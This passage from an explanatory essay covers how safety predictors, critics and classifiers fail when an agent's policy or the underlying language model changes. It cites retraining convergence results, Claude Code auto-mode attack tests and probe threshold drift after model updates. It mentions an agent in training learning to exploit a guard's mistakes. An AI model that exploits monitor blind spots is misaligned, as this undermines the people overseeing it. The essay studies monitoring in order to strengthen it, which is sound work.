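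Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single predictor if

sensitivity < curvature/smoothness

Sensitivity is the most the data can shift per unit change in the predictor's parameters. Curvature measures how steeply the training error must rise as the parameters move away from their best values. Smoothness, despite its name, is larger when the slope of the error changes more quickly. For the squared error in the aisle example, curvature and smoothness are equal, so the sensitivity must be below 1. With a sensitivity of 0.5, each retraining halves the distance to the final estimate.

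Alarm thresholds can break this condition because the agent's response changes abruptly at the threshold. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5 and 1 if it is lower. This would describe a robot that crawls safely through an aisle after an alarm and always crashes without one. Retraining sets the prediction to 1 after a crash and back to 0 after a safe trip, so the predictor never settles.

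Keeping all the old data stops the large swings, and the prediction approaches 0.5. But the robot still crashes on about half its trips, because the prediction keeps falling just below the threshold. Adding the robot's speed as an input solves the problem, because the predictor can then learn that driving fast causes a crash and crawling doesn't, which remains true even when the policy changes.

Retraining may converge to a poor predictor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which it converges to the predictor with the highest possible error on the data that results from its use. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes that the best predictor may not be stable, so retraining can move away from it.

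The condition also doesn't cover most modern danger predictors, because a neural network's training error generally lacks the required curvature. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the assumptions fails, so engineers have to test whether retraining helps.

### A critic that has seen only caution

A predictor's training data can be a poor match for the agent's policy from the start. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in safety critics for robots that work from camera images. Engineers usually train such a critic together with a policy whose only goal is safety, so most of the actions in its training data are cautious. In use, the critic evaluates the actions of a different policy, whose goal is to complete a task.

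In an example from Nakamura and colleagues, a robot arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The cautious policy may never grasp the bag, so the critic has little data for evaluating different ways to lift it. They therefore filled half the training buffer with runs by the task policy.

A test of the change used a fixed sequence of movements that always spilled the sweets without a filter. With a critic trained on both policies, the filter removed the dangerous part of the movement, and the arm slid the bag along the table. With a critic trained only on cautious runs, the arm moved erratically and spilled the sweets in 20% of trials.

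In a separate test with a trained task policy, the full method prevented all spills and raised the share of successful lifts from 38% to 80%. This gain doesn't isolate the effect of the mixed data, because the compared filters also differed in other ways. Sometimes the filter moved the arm into positions unfamiliar to the task policy, which then failed to lift the bag. The method also assumes the task policy stays fixed while the critic trains, so a later policy update could recreate the original problem.

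### Gains and losses from an update

Changing a predictor to catch new dangers can make it miss old ones. Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic had the safety organisation Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

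The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the original also missed 12% of the unseen set, then out of 1,000 attacks, the updated classifier caught about 60 that the original had missed and missed about 18 that the original had caught.

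The overall miss rate doesn't show these losses, which matter if users rely on the classifier to stop a particular kind of action. Engineers can look for them by keeping a set of actions that earlier versions caught and running each new version on it. Anthropic's account doesn't give false alarm rates before and after the update, so some of the gain could have come from blocking more actions overall.

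### One predictor across successive models

When a developer replaces the language model behind an agent, the policy changes all at once. In its announcement, Anthropic reports testing auto mode with three Claude models. None of the 720 attempts to hijack each model succeeded. But without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. At that rate, fewer than one success would be expected in 720 attempts even without the classifier, so the test can't show whether the classifier is equally accurate for each model.

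Better measurements exist for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Replacing the model can change a probe's input even when the prompt stays the same, which isn't a problem for a guard that reads only text. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model without changing the probes or thresholds.

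Eighteen comparisons covered 16 updates between public models. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. In the worst case it rose from 1.0% to 15.1%. The table shows four of the comparisons. Its last column gives the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one.

| Update | False alarm rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
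|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last training stage | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so an engineer monitoring only that number would not have noticed a problem. AUROC measures how well the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, and that ranking can stay the same when all the scores rise or fall together. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold from 1% to 15%.

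This kind of error is easy to correct. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report the repair, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false alarm rate to its target without new labels.

Other updates also damage the ranking. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for four purposes on two models. Storing a model's weights at lower precision reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, but fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for private information were the most fragile and had such drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes related to refusals. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also finds that fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests affects probes much more than lower precision does.

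Duan tested six layers of each model, whereas Shire and Kim's main results use only the layer where the original probe worked best. This may partly explain why Duan found larger drops in ranking.

The information a probe needs usually survives fine-tuning. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair uses unlabelled prompts to map the new activations back to the old ones. It fixed all 111 cases that needed it by Duan's criteria, which concern ranking. But Shire and Kim found that such repairs often left the threshold wrong. The false alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one fitting method and in 13 of 27 with another.

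These studies show that a threshold chosen for one model may not suit the next. They classify prompts, so they don't measure how well a probe would classify a new agent's actions.

### Choosing a remedy

Keeping old danger data prevents forgetting, but labels such as "fell within five steps" go out of date as the robot improves. By contrast, a Pong frame with the paddle in the forbidden zone is a catastrophe under any policy, and a record that the robot braked at a certain speed and stopped half a metre later remains true as long as the brakes and floor don't change. Engineers can therefore keep the physical record and recalculate the danger score for a different policy, although old data don't cover places the agent has never been.

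Labelled examples of the agent's new behaviour can fill that gap, and Saunders and colleagues suggest repeating the human oversight phase as the agent starts to act differently. This is the most direct remedy for unfamiliar states, but the labels are expensive, and retraining can make the predictor worse on cases it used to handle correctly. It is safer to add the new cases to the old ones than to discard the old ones, and then to check both how the predictor ranks states by danger and where the alarm threshold is set.

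A third remedy, used in DEA-RRL, is to estimate the risk that would remain if the fallback took over after the proposed action. This score doesn't depend on what the task policy would do next, so it stays valid when that policy changes, provided the fallback stays the same and does take over. In the earlier example, the position one metre from the edge has the same score for the erratic robot and the skilled one.

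*FAITH*, a safety-filter method from 2026, combines this approach with a large store of old data. Zhang and colleagues keep earlier unsafe and near-unsafe steps as the task policy changes, and score actions by the harm that would follow under a backup policy. To test whether the filter could be reused, they froze it and trained a new task policy with it in place. In a simple task, an object had to stay within a fixed distance of a central point, although the highest rewards lay outside that limit. The new policy stayed safe in 99.98% of the runs that began in states where safety was possible. In a simulated driving task, it stayed safe in every run.

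The filter needed experience of the backup policy to work this well. When Zhang and colleagues removed the runs in which the backup policy acted, average safety fell from 100% to 84% in the simple task and to 98% in the driving task. The 84% figure varied widely across three training runs. Nakamura and colleagues' critic had the reverse problem, because its data lacked the task policy's actions. A critic that judges whether a backup policy can rescue the agent needs data on both the actions that create the danger and those that would escape it.

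For a language-model agent, the fallback could be to stop and let the user take over. The guard would judge whether the user could still prevent serious harm after the proposed action. That judgment depends less on which model is acting. Scheduling a deletion for midnight would pass if the user will see it in time, but deleting the only copy of a database would not. The guard can still misjudge an unfamiliar command, and an agent in training can learn to exploit that mistake, as the Road Runner agent did.
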